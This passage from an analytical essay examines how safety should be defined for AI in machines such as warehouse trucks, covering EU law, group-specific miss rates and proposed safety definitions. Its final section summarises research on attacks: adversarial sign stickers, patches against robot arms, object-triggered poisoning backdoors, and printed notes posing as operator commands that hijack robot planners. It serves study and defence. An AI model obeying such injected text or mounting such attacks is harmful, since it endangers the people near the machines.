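Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks to all three protected interests throughout a system's life. They must examine their data for biases that could affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures against any they find. For the braking network, the provider would have to check whether the data include enough wheelchair users and people in unusual postures. An average failure rate over everyone who enters the aisle would not be enough. But the Act sets no maximum difference between groups, so a developer who finds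 that the network misses wheelchair users twice as often as other people still has to judge whether that is acceptable.

Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively and stay aware of automation bias. Article 15 requires protection against attacks, including poisoned training data and inputs crafted to mislead a model. These duties overlap with functional safety where the harm could be a collision, but they also apply where it would be discrimination or a loss of privacy.

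Loss of skill gets much less protection. The Act required companies to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, meaning the knowledge to use AI sensibly. The Omnibus weakened this to a duty to take measures that support AI literacy, and added that companies need not guarantee any particular level. Even the stronger version was about understanding AI, so a driver could be AI-literate and still gradually forget how to handle a truck without automatic braking.

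CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, have been drafting standards for the high-risk duties. Their risk management standard, prEN 18228, is a draft, as "pr" indicates, so it gives no presumption of conformity. It differs from ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management, because ISO 31000 starts from an organisation's own objectives, while the AI Act requires providers to consider what could happen to other people. In the Omnibus, EU lawmakers gave the late arrival of standards as one of the main reasons for postponing the high-risk rules.

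### Stress and corruption in the Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, covers the health and safety of people and, where appropriate, domestic animals, property and the environment. Article 1 does not mention fundamental rights, but the Regulation goes further than IEC 61508 on psychological strain and deliberate attack.

Under the ergonomics requirement, manufacturers must eliminate the operator's "discomfort, fatigue and physical and psychological stress" or reduce it to the minimum possible. Ways to do so include avoiding a work rate set by the machine and monitoring that requires long concentration. A manufacturer might argue that discomfort alone is not covered, because the requirements apply only where there is a hazard, which the European Union defines as a potential source of injury or damage to health. But that reading would leave the word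 "discomfort" with little effect.

The law defines an operator as a person who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine. A worker who picks goods from shelves while driverless trucks pass all day does none of these things, so protections for operators do not cover her. The section on moving parts fits her case better, since it requires manufacturers to adapt the prevention of psychological stress to situations in which people and machines share a space without working together. But it gives no measure of stress and no limit. An inspector could ask what the manufacturer had done about stress, and would find it hard to prove that it was too little.

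Where the circumstances and risks call for it, the control system must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation". Manufacturers must identify the software and data that are critical for compliance and protect them against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must collect evidence of any intervention in its software.

If an intruder alters the parameters of the truck's network, both requirements apply. A person who wears a pattern that hides him from the camera changes no software or data, so only the requirement on malicious attempts could oblige the manufacturer to protect against this. It is less clear whether workers who fool the camera to protect their bonus count as "third parties". Because the requirements are tied to safety, they don't cover an intruder who copies the pictures but leaves the brakes alone,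 which falls under data protection law.

CEN and CENELEC have been preparing a standard on corruption, EN 50742. In April 2026 they were aiming to publish it in October and hoped to have it listed before the Regulation applies in January. Manufacturers considered this too late. In its *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), CECIMO, the association of European machine tool makers, warned of "double compliance cycles" and asked the Commission to postpone the requirements until the Cyber Resilience Act takes effect in December 2027. At the April meeting, the Commission did not foresee a delay, and the Omnibus did not change the date.

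One requirement applies almost directly to the truck. Autonomous mobile machinery must work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices, carry devices intended to detect "any human" in its vicinity who could be at risk, or do both. "Any human" includes wheelchair users and people in dark raincoats. The text does not require manufacturers to compare detection rates, but a manufacturer who knew that the truck tended to miss wheelchair users would struggle to claim that it met this requirement.

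### Learning machines and outside assessment

The Regulation requires an outside body to assess machine learning systems that perform safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It does not define that phrase, which could cover any system whose behaviour comes from training, or only one that continues to learn after delivery.

The truck's network stops learning before the truck leaves the factory, so on the narrow reading it might not require outside assessment. It might also fall outside the AI Act's high-risk class, because a safety component is high-risk only if the product must undergo such an assessment. TR 5469 rules out learning in operation wherever AI could affect safety, so the narrow reading would apply the strictest legal treatment only to machines that engineers following TR 5469 would not build.

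In an undated position paper, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) considers the Regulation clear enough. It was responding to industry associations that wanted to postpone outside assessment of AI until at least 24 months after the Commission settles the topic in its official guide. ETUC objected that nobody knew when the guide would be ready. It also pointed out that assessment bodies can gain accreditation without harmonised standards, by showing that they have competent staff and procedures that follow the state of the art. The guide will not be binding, so the courts may eventually have to decide what "self-evolving" means.

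### What the Digital Omnibus changed for machinery

Annex I of the AI Act lists EU product laws in two sections. The Act's duties for high-risk AI apply directly to products under Section A. For products under Section B, which include road vehicles and aircraft, nearly all of these duties apply to manufacturers only through the laws for each sector. The Omnibus, which became law on 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

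In return, the Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that Parliament and the Council empower it to adopt. Either institution can block them within two months. The requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data, records, transparency, oversight, accuracy and security. They must also reflect its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Until there are AI standards under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act.

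The case for the change is that two laws covering the same machine create duplicate work. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, explains that a manufacturer should no longer need separate conformity assessments for the AI component and the complete machine. The lawmakers also cited the specific nature of machinery. The Machinery Regulation already requires a truck maker to analyse hazards, protect software and keep records, so the company could reasonably prefer one set of requirements to two that use different terms.

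In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) present the case of the trade union confederation ETUC. They argue that machinery now lacks rules equivalent to the AI Act's on data, bias, cybersecurity and quality management, and that nobody knows how completely the Commission will transfer those rules. In their example, a forklift's AI is supposed to brake before a collision but fails to recognise a worker who steps out from behind some boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. Standards cannot supply the missing rules because they explain how to meet legal requirements and cannot create new ones.

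They also argue that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication, and the Omnibus supports this. One of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) describes the AI Act as complementing product laws "without duplicating them" and lists three provisions that let companies combine their procedures. A few paragraphs later, the recital on machinery says only that the AI Act and machinery law "might lead to overlaps", which is a weaker justification than proof that they do.

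The unions overstate other parts of their case. The Machinery Regulation does contain rules for AI. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must stay within their defined task and movement space. Their makers must also enable the recording of data on safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. If this rule covers the forklift, the near miss would be recorded. But the data may be used only to prove conformity to an authority that requests them, so this provision would give the driver and the safety representative no right to see them. The same restriction keeps the company from using the data to check up on workers.

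The Omnibus also did not remove any duties that manufacturers were already performing, because the AI Act's high-risk rules for products were not due to start until August 2027. It postponed them to 2 August 2028 for the products that remain in Section A, such as lifts. The rules for trucks will start on the same day if the Commission meets its deadline. If it is late, only the rules for lifts will start then.

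The content of the delegated acts is harder to predict. The Commission has to ensure that the AI Act's relevant requirements "are reflected", and to provide a consistent level of protection. But its power is to add health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which is a law about health and safety. Suppose the network raises false alarms mainly for women in headscarves, and supervisors blame the women for the delays, but nobody is injured. The AI Act's objectives would support a duty to look for this kind of bias, but manufacturers could argue that such a duty falls outside the subject of the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP concludes that the practical effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

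The list of duties that the Commission must carry over omits some, including the duty in Article 26 of the AI Act for employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. The warehouse company would still have to inform them about the program that records walking speeds, because that program remains directly under the AI Act. It would not have to do so for the braking network unless national labour law or the delegated acts required it.

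To measure how often the network misses wheelchair users, a developer may need pictures that reveal a disability, which is sensitive personal data. A new article in the AI Act lets developers process such data to detect bias if they follow strict safeguards and if other data, including synthetic data, would not work. But this article is not among the few provisions that still apply to high-risk AI in machinery. Read literally, the Omnibus leaves truck makers without this permission, even though the Commission is supposed to give them a duty that they may need it to fulfil.

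The rules on serious incidents could widen the range of events that machinery makers must report. Under the AI Act, serious incidents include death, serious damage to health or property, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. If the Commission adopts that definition unchanged, a maker would have to report an incident in which its crane permanently disabled a power station, even if no one was injured.

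### Compensation for psychological harm

The rules above cover what manufacturers must do before and after they sell a machine. The revised Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853 sets out when an injured person can claim compensation for a defective product without proving negligence. It expressly includes software and covers medically recognised damage to psychological health.

If the truck fails to stop because of a defect and crushes a worker's leg, the worker can claim under the Directive for the leg and for any resulting post-traumatic stress disorder. A colleague who finds the trucks exhausting but has no diagnosis cannot claim. The company cannot recover the cost of a toppled rack under the Directive, because it excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. Under its recitals, privacy infringements and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves, although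 victims can claim under other laws. The Directive is therefore wider than IEC 61508 on some points and narrower on others.

The revised Product Liability Directive also gives the Machinery Regulation more force. A court must presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the damage. If a truck maker failed to protect the network against corruption and an attacker used that weakness to cause a collision, the maker would be in a weak position in court. The attacker's part would not reduce the maker's liability to the victim.

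### A comparison with Great Britain

Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, found that the EU's rules for approving automated vehicles define neither safety nor risk. The rules do define unreasonable risk, as a level of risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than that of a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance, this definition doesn't cover the risk to the patient waiting at home, who is neither an occupant nor a road user.

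Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving vehicle to travel both safely and legally, where "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. A robotaxi that regularly stopped where stopping is forbidden could fail this test without endangering anyone. The test therefore covers traffic infractions as well as physical harm, but not privacy or equal treatment.

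The warehouse truck never goes on a public road, so it is covered by the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 rather than the 2024 Act. The 1974 Act requires employers to protect the health, safety and welfare of their workers as far as is reasonably practicable, and its definition of personal injury includes any impairment of a person's mental condition. A British worker worn down by three years beside the trucks would not have to identify a hazardous event, but the duty would fall mainly on the employer, who may know very little about how the network works.

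## Arguments for and against widening the definition of safety

Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed* drew attention to two kinds of loss that car makers and regulators had dismissed: harm to pedestrians, and injuries from the "second collision", when a car's occupants hit its interior in a crash. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, uses this history to argue that whether a product is acceptable depends on which losses people count.

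The harms Nader added were still injuries, so engineers could count them with existing methods. Some current proposals would also bring delayed ambulances, unequal treatment and loss of privacy into the definition of safety. The law already protects people against several of these harms. The dispute is whether safety engineers should address them too or leave them to people with other methods.

### Harm from a truck that works as designed

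*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) notes that SOTIF drops the assumption that a system is safe if it works as intended. In cars, a component whose failure poses little risk is rated QM, which means that ordinary quality management is enough. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) points out that a QM component can still contribute to a SOTIF hazard.

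Suppose the warehouse truck has a program that adjusts the camera's exposure, and the truck stops whenever that program crashes. Program crashes are then harmless. But if the program runs as designed and makes dark clothing blend into the floor, the truck may hit someone.

SOTIF also has limits. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats and "feature abuse", meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use. If the truck were a road vehicle, feature abuse would probably include workers fooling its camera to protect their bonus.

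Koopman and Widen also doubt that developers can find enough of the hazardous scenarios before release, as ISO 21448 assumes, if the hazards are numerous and each very rare. For example, there might be 1,000 different oddities, such as a worker carrying a mirror, each of which appears in one aisle entry in a million and makes the network fail every time. Developers could test for years without meeting most of them, but together they would cause a miss in one entry in 1,000, which is half of what the truck is allowed.

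The counterargument is that these cases don't require a new definition of harm. A patient who dies because a robotaxi blocked an ambulance has suffered physical harm, and analysts could list "vehicle blocks an emergency route" as a hazardous event. They could not list every such interaction, and Koopman and Widen agree that analysing them all is usually beyond the scope and resources of a vehicle's safety team. They suggest rules of behaviour instead. For example, a robotaxi could be required to leave the travel lane whenever a fire truck with its siren on is near, whatever collision risk its software estimates. The warehouse equivalent might be a rule never to stop in front of a fire door, which an engineer could specify and test like any other function.

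This argument therefore makes a good case for covering more causes of harm, but a much weaker one for covering more kinds of harm, because nobody is injured if a blocked ambulance still arrives in time.

### An average that hides who bears the risk

As a hypothetical example, suppose the truck is allowed to miss at most 0.2% of the people who enter the aisle. Wheelchair users make 5% of the entries, and the truck misses them 2% of the time and everyone else 0.1% of the time.

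| | Share of entries | Miss rate | Contribution to the average | Risk reduction factor | SIL range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wheelchair users | 5% | 2% | 0.1% | 50 | 1 |
| Everyone else | 95% | 0.1% | 0.095% | 1,000 | 2 |
| All entries | 100% | 0.195% | 0.195% | About 513 | 2 |

The truck meets its target and its average is in the SIL 2 range, but wheelchair users get only SIL 1 protection. They account for just over half of the misses, although they make only one entry in twenty.

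Using SIL ranges for perception errors is a simplification, since the numerical targets apply only to random hardware faults. This matters because a 2% miss rate could mean either that every wheelchair user has a 2% chance of being missed on each entry, or that the network never detects one unusual model of wheelchair, which one wheelchair user in fifty has. Users of that model would have no protection at all. The average for wheelchair users wouldn't show this, just as the overall average doesn't show the miss rate for wheelchair users.

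Accident records would not make the inequality obvious either. Across a thousand such trucks, there would be about 500 entries a year. If every miss led to a collision, there would be about five collisions with wheelchair users and five with everyone else over ten years. Someone reading only the accident reports could conclude that the truck is equally safe for both groups.

A change that reduces total harm can still leave one group worse off, which is known as a risk transfer. Suppose the developers retrain the network, and the miss rate falls to 0.05% for most people but rises to 2.5% for wheelchair users. The average miss rate still falls, from 0.195% to about 0.17%. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, quote another researcher's example of an automated vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians.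 It saves 900 lives on balance, but many people would still object to it.

Koopman's *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* gives a larger example. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, including 7,522 pedestrians in 2022. If robotaxis protected their passengers perfectly but tripled the risk to pedestrians, total deaths would fall by almost half, while people who could not afford a robotaxi would be in far more danger on foot. The example is hypothetical and deliberately extreme. It shows that reducing total deaths is not enough to make a system acceptable to everyone, but it does not show how often risk shifts from one group to another in this way.

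Averages can also hide which part of a machine makes it safe. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. For example, a manufacturer might add automatic emergency braking, which prevents many crashes, and then an automated driving feature that causes some. The car still crashes less often than the average older car, so the driving feature appears safe. They cite an analysis in which early users of an automation feature had an estimated crash rate 11% higher with the feature on than with it off, after adjustment for driving conditions.

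Defenders of current practice can reply that some industries set limits for the most exposed person, so safety engineers do not rely only on averages. Radiation protection limits each worker's dose, even when the average across the plant is low. For road vehicles, Koopman and Widen report a 2020 recommendation to the European Commission that no category of road user should be at greater risk, even if total harm falls.

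A limit on yearly risk is not equivalent to a limit on each group's miss rate. The most exposed person is usually the one who meets the hazard most often. If the truck misses a wheelchair user at 2% of entries and another person at 0.1%, the other person bears the same yearly risk by entering the aisle twenty times as often, since 20 × 0.1% = 2%. The truck could therefore meet a yearly limit for both people, although it is twenty times more likely to miss the wheelchair user at each entry. Only a limit on each group's miss rate would reveal the difference.

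Such a limit is difficult to apply because someone must choose the groups and then find enough evidence for each. Koopman and Widen's list of people who might be at particular risk includes children, the elderly, road workers, people with darker skin and people in distinctive ethnic clothing. To show with 95% confidence that a miss rate is below 0.2%, a developer needs roughly 1,500 independent trials with no misses. Ten groups would require 15,000 trials, and 1,500 pictures of the same wheelchair would not count as independent. A manufacturer could reasonably object that an open-ended list of groups would require too much testing, but this would not be an objection to the principle behind the limit.

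### Rights on a scale of probability and severity

Dignity, privacy and equality are harder to include in a definition of safety, because some legal scholars think it contradictory to measure the value of a fundamental right at all. If they are correct, adding rights to the list of harms would not be enough, because a definition of risk as probability and severity could not be applied to rights.

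Gasiola and colleagues address this objection in their analysis of the AI Act by examining each part of the Act's definition of risk.

Probability depends on what one counts as the event. Suppose the chance that a supervisor misuses the truck's pictures on any one shift is one in 10,000. Over 1,000 shifts, the chance of at least one misuse is nearly 10%. A company that wants a low figure can report the risk per shift, while a trade union can report the risk over the year. But the truck films everyone who passes, so the probability of being recorded is 1, and people can disagree only about how serious the recording is and whether the company has a good enough reason for it.

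The severity of an effect on fundamental rights has no obvious unit. An EU court ordered the European Commission to pay a man €400 for unlawfully transferring his personal data abroad, but the Commission has stated that effects on fundamental rights cannot be quantified, at least not in money. Gasiola and colleagues propose ranking interferences with rights by seriousness. Courts do something similar when they decide that one right outweighs another.

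Ranking harms by severity is not enough to calculate risk as severity times probability, because the result depends on the numbers assigned to the ranks. For example, if a minor intrusion has a value of 1 and a probability of 50%, and a serious one has a value of 2 and a probability of 20%, the products are 0.5 and 0.4, so the minor intrusion is the greater risk. If the serious intrusion has a value of 3 instead, the ranking and the probabilities stay the same, but its product rises to 0.6 and it becomes the greater risk.

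Gasiola and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by dropping the assumption that "combination" must mean multiplying probability by severity. Multiplication can rate an extreme but very unlikely harm as a minor risk. They argue that the AI Act considers severity first and probability afterwards. For example, it bans the police from using real-time biometric identification in public places, with some exceptions, however unlikely harm is in a particular case. They combine this approach with a balancing test that weighs the risk against the system's purpose, and then the benefit of regulation against its cost. Under this test, an interference with the recognised core of a right always outweighs the system's purpose.

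The conclusion that rights and quantification are compatible is convincing for a regulator who has to sort AI systems into a few classes, but less so for an engineer who needs a target failure rate. The engineer's obstacle is that covert filming has neither an agreed severity ranking nor a tolerable rate. Functional safety also uses ordered categories, and ISO 26262 derives its integrity levels from classes of severity, exposure and controllability. But people broadly agree that a crushed leg is worse than a bruise, and they can negotiate a tolerable rate for each. If a severity-first test found covert filming unacceptable, the company would stop filming rather than try to meet a failure-rate target such as SIL 2.

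Gasiola and colleagues also warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose whichever interpretation gives the lowest risk. A company might collect little data, observe no harm and report a probability of zero. They recommend asking for estimates under several interpretations. In principle, companies could do the same with physical safety risks, but an outside assessor can usually compare those claims with accident records.

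Even a definition of safety that included every harm would leave out some concerns. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, favour a very wide definition of AI safety as a research field, covering all work that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. But they accept that questions of power and legitimacy are not naturally questions of harm, and that accountability is mainly about justice for those already harmed. Workers could object that nobody consulted them before the truck started filming, and their objection would hold even if the pictures never harmed anyone.

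### Koopman and Widen's definitions

Koopman and Widen respond to all three problems by redefining safety. They published their *Proposed new definitions for safety (Draft)* (2024) in the public domain so that standards committees could adopt the definitions, and revised them for the paper that followed. The table gives the final versions, slightly reworded.

| Term | Proposed definition | What it adds |
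| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss | An adverse outcome, including injury or death of people or animals, damage to property, the environment or the system itself, and negative societal externalities | Costs to society, such as a blocked ambulance, count even if nobody is hurt |
| Risk | The probability of a loss, or of a pattern of losses, combined with the importance of the consequences to stakeholders | A pattern can matter more than the sum of its events, for example if the victims are mostly from one group |
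| Safety constraint | A limit that stakeholder requirements place on risk or on other aspects of the system | People other than the designers can set conditions, and these need not be about risk |
| Safety engineering | A methodical process of ensuring that a system meets all its safety constraints throughout its life, with at least hazard analysis, risk assessment, risk mitigation, validation and feedback from the field | Work continues after release, and hazard analysis has to address every constraint |
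| Safety case | A structured argument, backed by evidence, that is compelling, comprehensible and sound, and shows that safety engineering has ensured that the system meets a comprehensive set of safety constraints | The argument no longer applies only "in a given environment", so it must deal with what happens when the system leaves the conditions it was built for |
| Acceptable | Meeting all safety constraints, as a safety case shows | It replaces "safe" on its own, and the constraints must make clear to whom the system is acceptable |

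The most important change is from minimising a total to meeting several limits at once. For example, one limit could require the truck to miss no more than 0.2% of all people who enter, and another could require it to miss no more than 0.2% of any identified group. A truck with the figures in the earlier table would meet the first limit but not the second, and no improvement for other people could make up for that. Koopman takes this idea from the economist Herbert Simon, who called it "satisficing". Designers set a threshold for each requirement, accept a design that meets them all, and treat further improvement as optional. Koopman rejects a single weighted score because the weights let one group's concerns override another's.

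In the draft, a safety constraint could limit only risk. The final version makes a small change by adding "other aspects of the system", which allows a rule such as "the truck deletes every picture within a minute". People can write and check that rule without estimating the probability or severity of a privacy harm. This avoids the measurement problem that Gasiola and colleagues struggle with, although somebody still has to decide that the rule is worth having.

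The draft explicitly allows a constraint to apply even if it increases net risk. The deletion rule might increase it, because the developers would lose pictures that could teach them about people in dark raincoats. Koopman and Widen's own example is a car that rolls through stop signs when the junction looks clear. They expect that people would not accept a car programmed to break the law, even if a study showed that rolling through prevented rear-end collisions.

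Nolte and colleagues support a wider view of safety but criticise these definitions. They argue that existing definitions of risk are already broad enough, and that the new term "loss" describes the effects of harm rather than the harm itself. They would keep the usual formula, which combines probability and severity, and redefine harm as the violation of stakeholders' values, which could include mobility and obedience to the law as well as physical wellbeing. This is tidier because it changes only one term, but keeping the formula leaves the problem of measuring rights unsolved.

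Both proposals depend heavily on the word "stakeholder". Koopman and Widen observe that their definition requires developers to identify the people who might suffer losses, but it doesn't settle what happens when those people disagree. The warehouse workers may want the truck to delete its pictures, while the insurer wants it to keep a record of every near miss. If both demands are constraints, no truck can be acceptable. Someone has to decide which demands count, and the definitions, which Koopman and Widen describe as the start of a discussion, do not specify who.

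### The case for a narrow discipline

Engineers who define safety narrowly can make claims that others can test. A test could show that "the truck stops for at least 99.8% of entries" is false, but it is hard to imagine a test of "the truck respects human dignity". *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, defines safety broadly, as the absence of harm to people or the environment. But it also holds that assurance requires an intended use, and that acceptable thresholds differ between sectors such as education and health care. A certificate of safety in this broad sense would mean very little unless it stated a use and a threshold.

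Difficulty of testing is a good reason to object to vague values, but not to precise rules. An inspector can check whether the truck deletes its pictures within a minute more easily than whether it misses fewer than 2 people in 1,000, so testability does not distinguish physical harm from other concerns.

The shortage of competent assessors is a more practical problem. After discussions with representatives of industry, accident insurers and standards bodies, Adler and Klaes reported in 2022 that people with a strong background in both safety and data science were extremely rare. There were also no agreed criteria to ensure that different auditors would reach the same verdict on the same safety case. If auditors also had to judge questions of privacy law and occupational stress, their verdicts would probably differ even more. A company could hire a team of different specialists, but each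 would then assess a separate part of the case, which is close to how the work would be divided under a narrow definition of safety.

A wider definition also makes responsibility harder to assign. The truck's maker controls the network and the brakes, while the warehouse company decides how long shifts last, who sees the pictures and whether a stop costs anyone a bonus. If safety included psychological strain, the maker would have to vouch for conditions it cannot control. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) ties the word "safety" to particular methods, including hazard analysis, risk reduction and safety integrity. On that view, an engineer should be responsible for what those methods can establish.

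German rules for automated vehicles show what can go wrong when broad duties have no defined limits. According to Nolte and colleagues, one provision says that such a vehicle must neither impair traffic safety or traffic flow nor endanger anyone's life and limb. Read literally, this requires zero risk, which would forbid the vehicle from operating at all. Developers then cannot know which compromises the law allows and may have to wait for a court to decide.

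The most serious worry is that a wider definition would let companies trade physical protection against other values. Nolte and colleagues explicitly want developers to balance physical wellbeing against mobility. Under such a definition, a manufacturer could describe a truck as safer overall because it delivers pallets faster, even though it hits more people.

Such trades also occur under the narrow definition, since any truck that moves accepts some risk for the sake of its work. But the narrow definition sets a limit, the tolerable risk, that no commercial benefit can override. Koopman and Widen's constraints can preserve that limit if the physical target is one of them, and Koopman rules out letting one aspect of safety fall below its threshold to improve another. The constraints do permit trades above the threshold. If keeping pictures would bring the miss rate down to 0.1% and deleting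 them leaves it at 0.19%, the company may delete them, and some people will be hurt who would otherwise have been spared. Workers might well choose that, but the decision should be explicit, and they should see both numbers.

A narrow definition of safety also has a drawback. Harding and Kirk-Giannini warn that if AI safety means only engineering, developers can claim to be committed to safety while ignoring research that uses other methods. Similarly, people who see "SIL 2" in a truck's brochure may assume that the truck is harmless in every respect. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini are defining a research field, which can include many methods and does not have to issue certificates. They object to equating AI safety with engineering because engineering methods do not suit every problem, which is also a reason not to extend those methods to privacy and legitimacy.

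### What belongs inside functional safety

Of the changes under discussion, a separate limit on the miss rate for each group has the strongest case for inclusion in functional safety itself, because it uses the existing definition of harm, target and kind of evidence. A committee could add it to IEC 61508 or to a machinery standard without adopting any theory of fairness, since a wheelchair user's crushed leg is already a failure of protection under the standard.

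The definition of safety should also cover harm from systems that work as designed, whether committees add it to the functional safety standards or keep it in a companion such as ISO 21448. Either way, this harm has to be analyzed together with harm from malfunctions. The exposure program on the truck needs both kinds of scrutiny, because a team that looked only for crashes would approve it. Collisions caused by attackers belong in the same hazard analysis, although stopping the attackers requires security specialists.

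The case for including psychological injury depends on how the injury arises. The British defence standard Def Stan 00-56, which Koopman and Widen quote, already includes it in the definition of harm, so a safety standard can cover it. The usual analysis could apply to a driver traumatised by a near miss, because there is an event to prevent. Gradual strain has no such event, and an occupational health specialist is better placed to deal with it than an engineer using a SIL table.

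Privacy and dignity concerns call for other work alongside functional safety, as do discrimination and public service delays that injure nobody. Koopman and Widen want a wider definition of safety, but their proposal is compatible with this division. They recommend their terms mainly for UL 4600, which covers the whole autonomous vehicle, and accept that ISO 26262 may keep narrower terms as long as it does not obstruct teams that use the wider ones.

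Advocates of a wider definition have a good reason for wanting the wider terms written down somewhere. A company that cares mainly about compliance will read a definition in whichever way costs least, so safety can't depend on engineers interpreting "harm" broadly. Work on concerns outside functional safety therefore needs its own binding requirements, and the people doing it need a way to inform the functional safety engineers. For example, if the company agrees to delete a truck's pictures within a minute, the engineers responsible for the braking network have to know, because they must then find another way to learn which people the network fails to detect.

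## Experiments on deliberate attacks against AI in safety-relevant systems

The truck's SIL calculation is valid only if nobody is trying to make the truck fail. If most misses involve a certain posture in a certain light, an attacker who knows this can arrange those conditions, and the chance of a miss is then close to 100%.

Attackers can also defeat several protections at once. The gate switch and the camera together reduce the risk by a factor of 10 × 50 = 500, but only if they fail independently. Somebody who jams the switch and then fools the camera removes the entire reduction.

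Attacks have no stable rate either. Attackers adapt in a way that physical wear does not, so when a manufacturer fixes one weakness, they look for another. Once someone publishes a weakness, it can soon affect every truck with the same network. A record of no attacks may mean that the truck is secure, or only that nobody has tried to attack it.

All of this applies to ordinary software too, but AI gives attackers more ways to attack. They can change what a model perceives, for instance with a printed pattern, without tampering with its software. They can poison the training data so that the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. If they can copy a model or query it freely, they can rehearse an attack in private. In prompt injection, they hide instructions in a document or write them on a note in front of the camera, and a model that reads text may follow them.

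### Traffic signs and commercial cars

Researchers have long attacked traffic-sign recognition in the laboratory, and *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first success against a commercial car. But most later work used academic models. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a paper for the NDSS 2025 security conference, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether the published attacks also work on commercial cars.

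The researchers borrowed or rented four popular car models and tried to use stickers to keep them from detecting stop signs and 25 mph signs. Since carmakers don't publish their software, the researchers designed each sticker against a publicly available AI model and hoped it would also work on the car. They reproduced three published attack methods and used two AI models for each. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limit signs, so there were five pairs of car and sign. Testing every method and AI model on each pair gave 30 combinations. The researchers drove each combination three times at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park in sunshine.

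Only two combinations worked, for an overall success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Those two worked in all three runs, and both hid the stop sign from the same car. The method with the highest published success rate, 89.8%, never worked, while one with a published rate of 18.9% did. Laboratory success rates were therefore a poor guide to which cars were vulnerable to which attacks.

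Wang and colleagues suggest that memory explains part of the difference. Three of the four cars remembered a sign until they had passed it, even if it had been out of sight for a minute. A sticker that hides a sign from such a car has to work at every moment when the car could recognise the sign, whereas an attack that makes the car detect a sign that isn't there only has to work once. Suppose there are ten such moments and an attack has a 90% chance of working at each, independently of the others. It would hide a real sign only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), but a fake sign would almost certainly register. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, some hiding attacks with published success rates of 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time.

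Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because the one car without it withstood all six attacks, and the car that they fooled had it. The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023, but this figure counts all the sales of five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four brands.

A similar memory would help the warehouse truck, since a person who was visible for even a second would be harder to hide afterwards. But false alarms would also last longer. The memory would still be worthwhile for preventing collisions, but it would help an attacker who wants to bring the warehouse to a halt.

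### Robots that act on images and text

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction directly into robot movements. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) tests one such model on a real robot arm with an overhead camera. A printed pattern placed in the workspace cut the arm's success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials per condition. These drops are far too large to be due to chance. However, the arm failed 28% of the time on the first task and 42% on the second even without an attack, so it is far from ready for a safety function and may be easier to disrupt than a mature product.

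Even a small amount of poisoned data had a strong effect. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), researchers trained a robot arm on four tasks, with 200 normal demonstrations for each and two that taught it to do the attacker's task instead when an extra object was present. With that object in view, the arm completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials and failed its own in 72. The 46 completions are the better measure of the attack, because the arm also failed its own task in 32 of 80 trials without the object but would be unlikely to complete the attacker's task by accident. Acceptance tests would probably not reveal such a weakness unless the testers included the extra object.

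Some robots use a vision-language model to plan their actions from an image and a command. In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) had three models plan how to sort plastic fruit and vegetables with printed notes placed among them. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the note instead of the operator's command most often, in 29.4% of its trials. GPT-4o did so in 27.0%, but Qwen3-VL-32B in only 5.0%. A harmless greeting on the note never changed the outcome.

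Notes worked best when they were written as if they came from an operator, the system or a safety authority, and never worked when they looked like ordinary labels. More detailed commands didn't protect the robot. GPT-4o and Gemini were most vulnerable when the operator had stated the sorting rule explicitly, because the note could then replace it.

Samarakoon and colleagues split each success rate into how often a model mentioned the note in its reasoning and how often it obeyed the note after mentioning it.

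| Model | Mentioned the note | Obeyed if it mentioned the note | Attack success | With a warning to ignore text | With a second check of the plan | With text masked |
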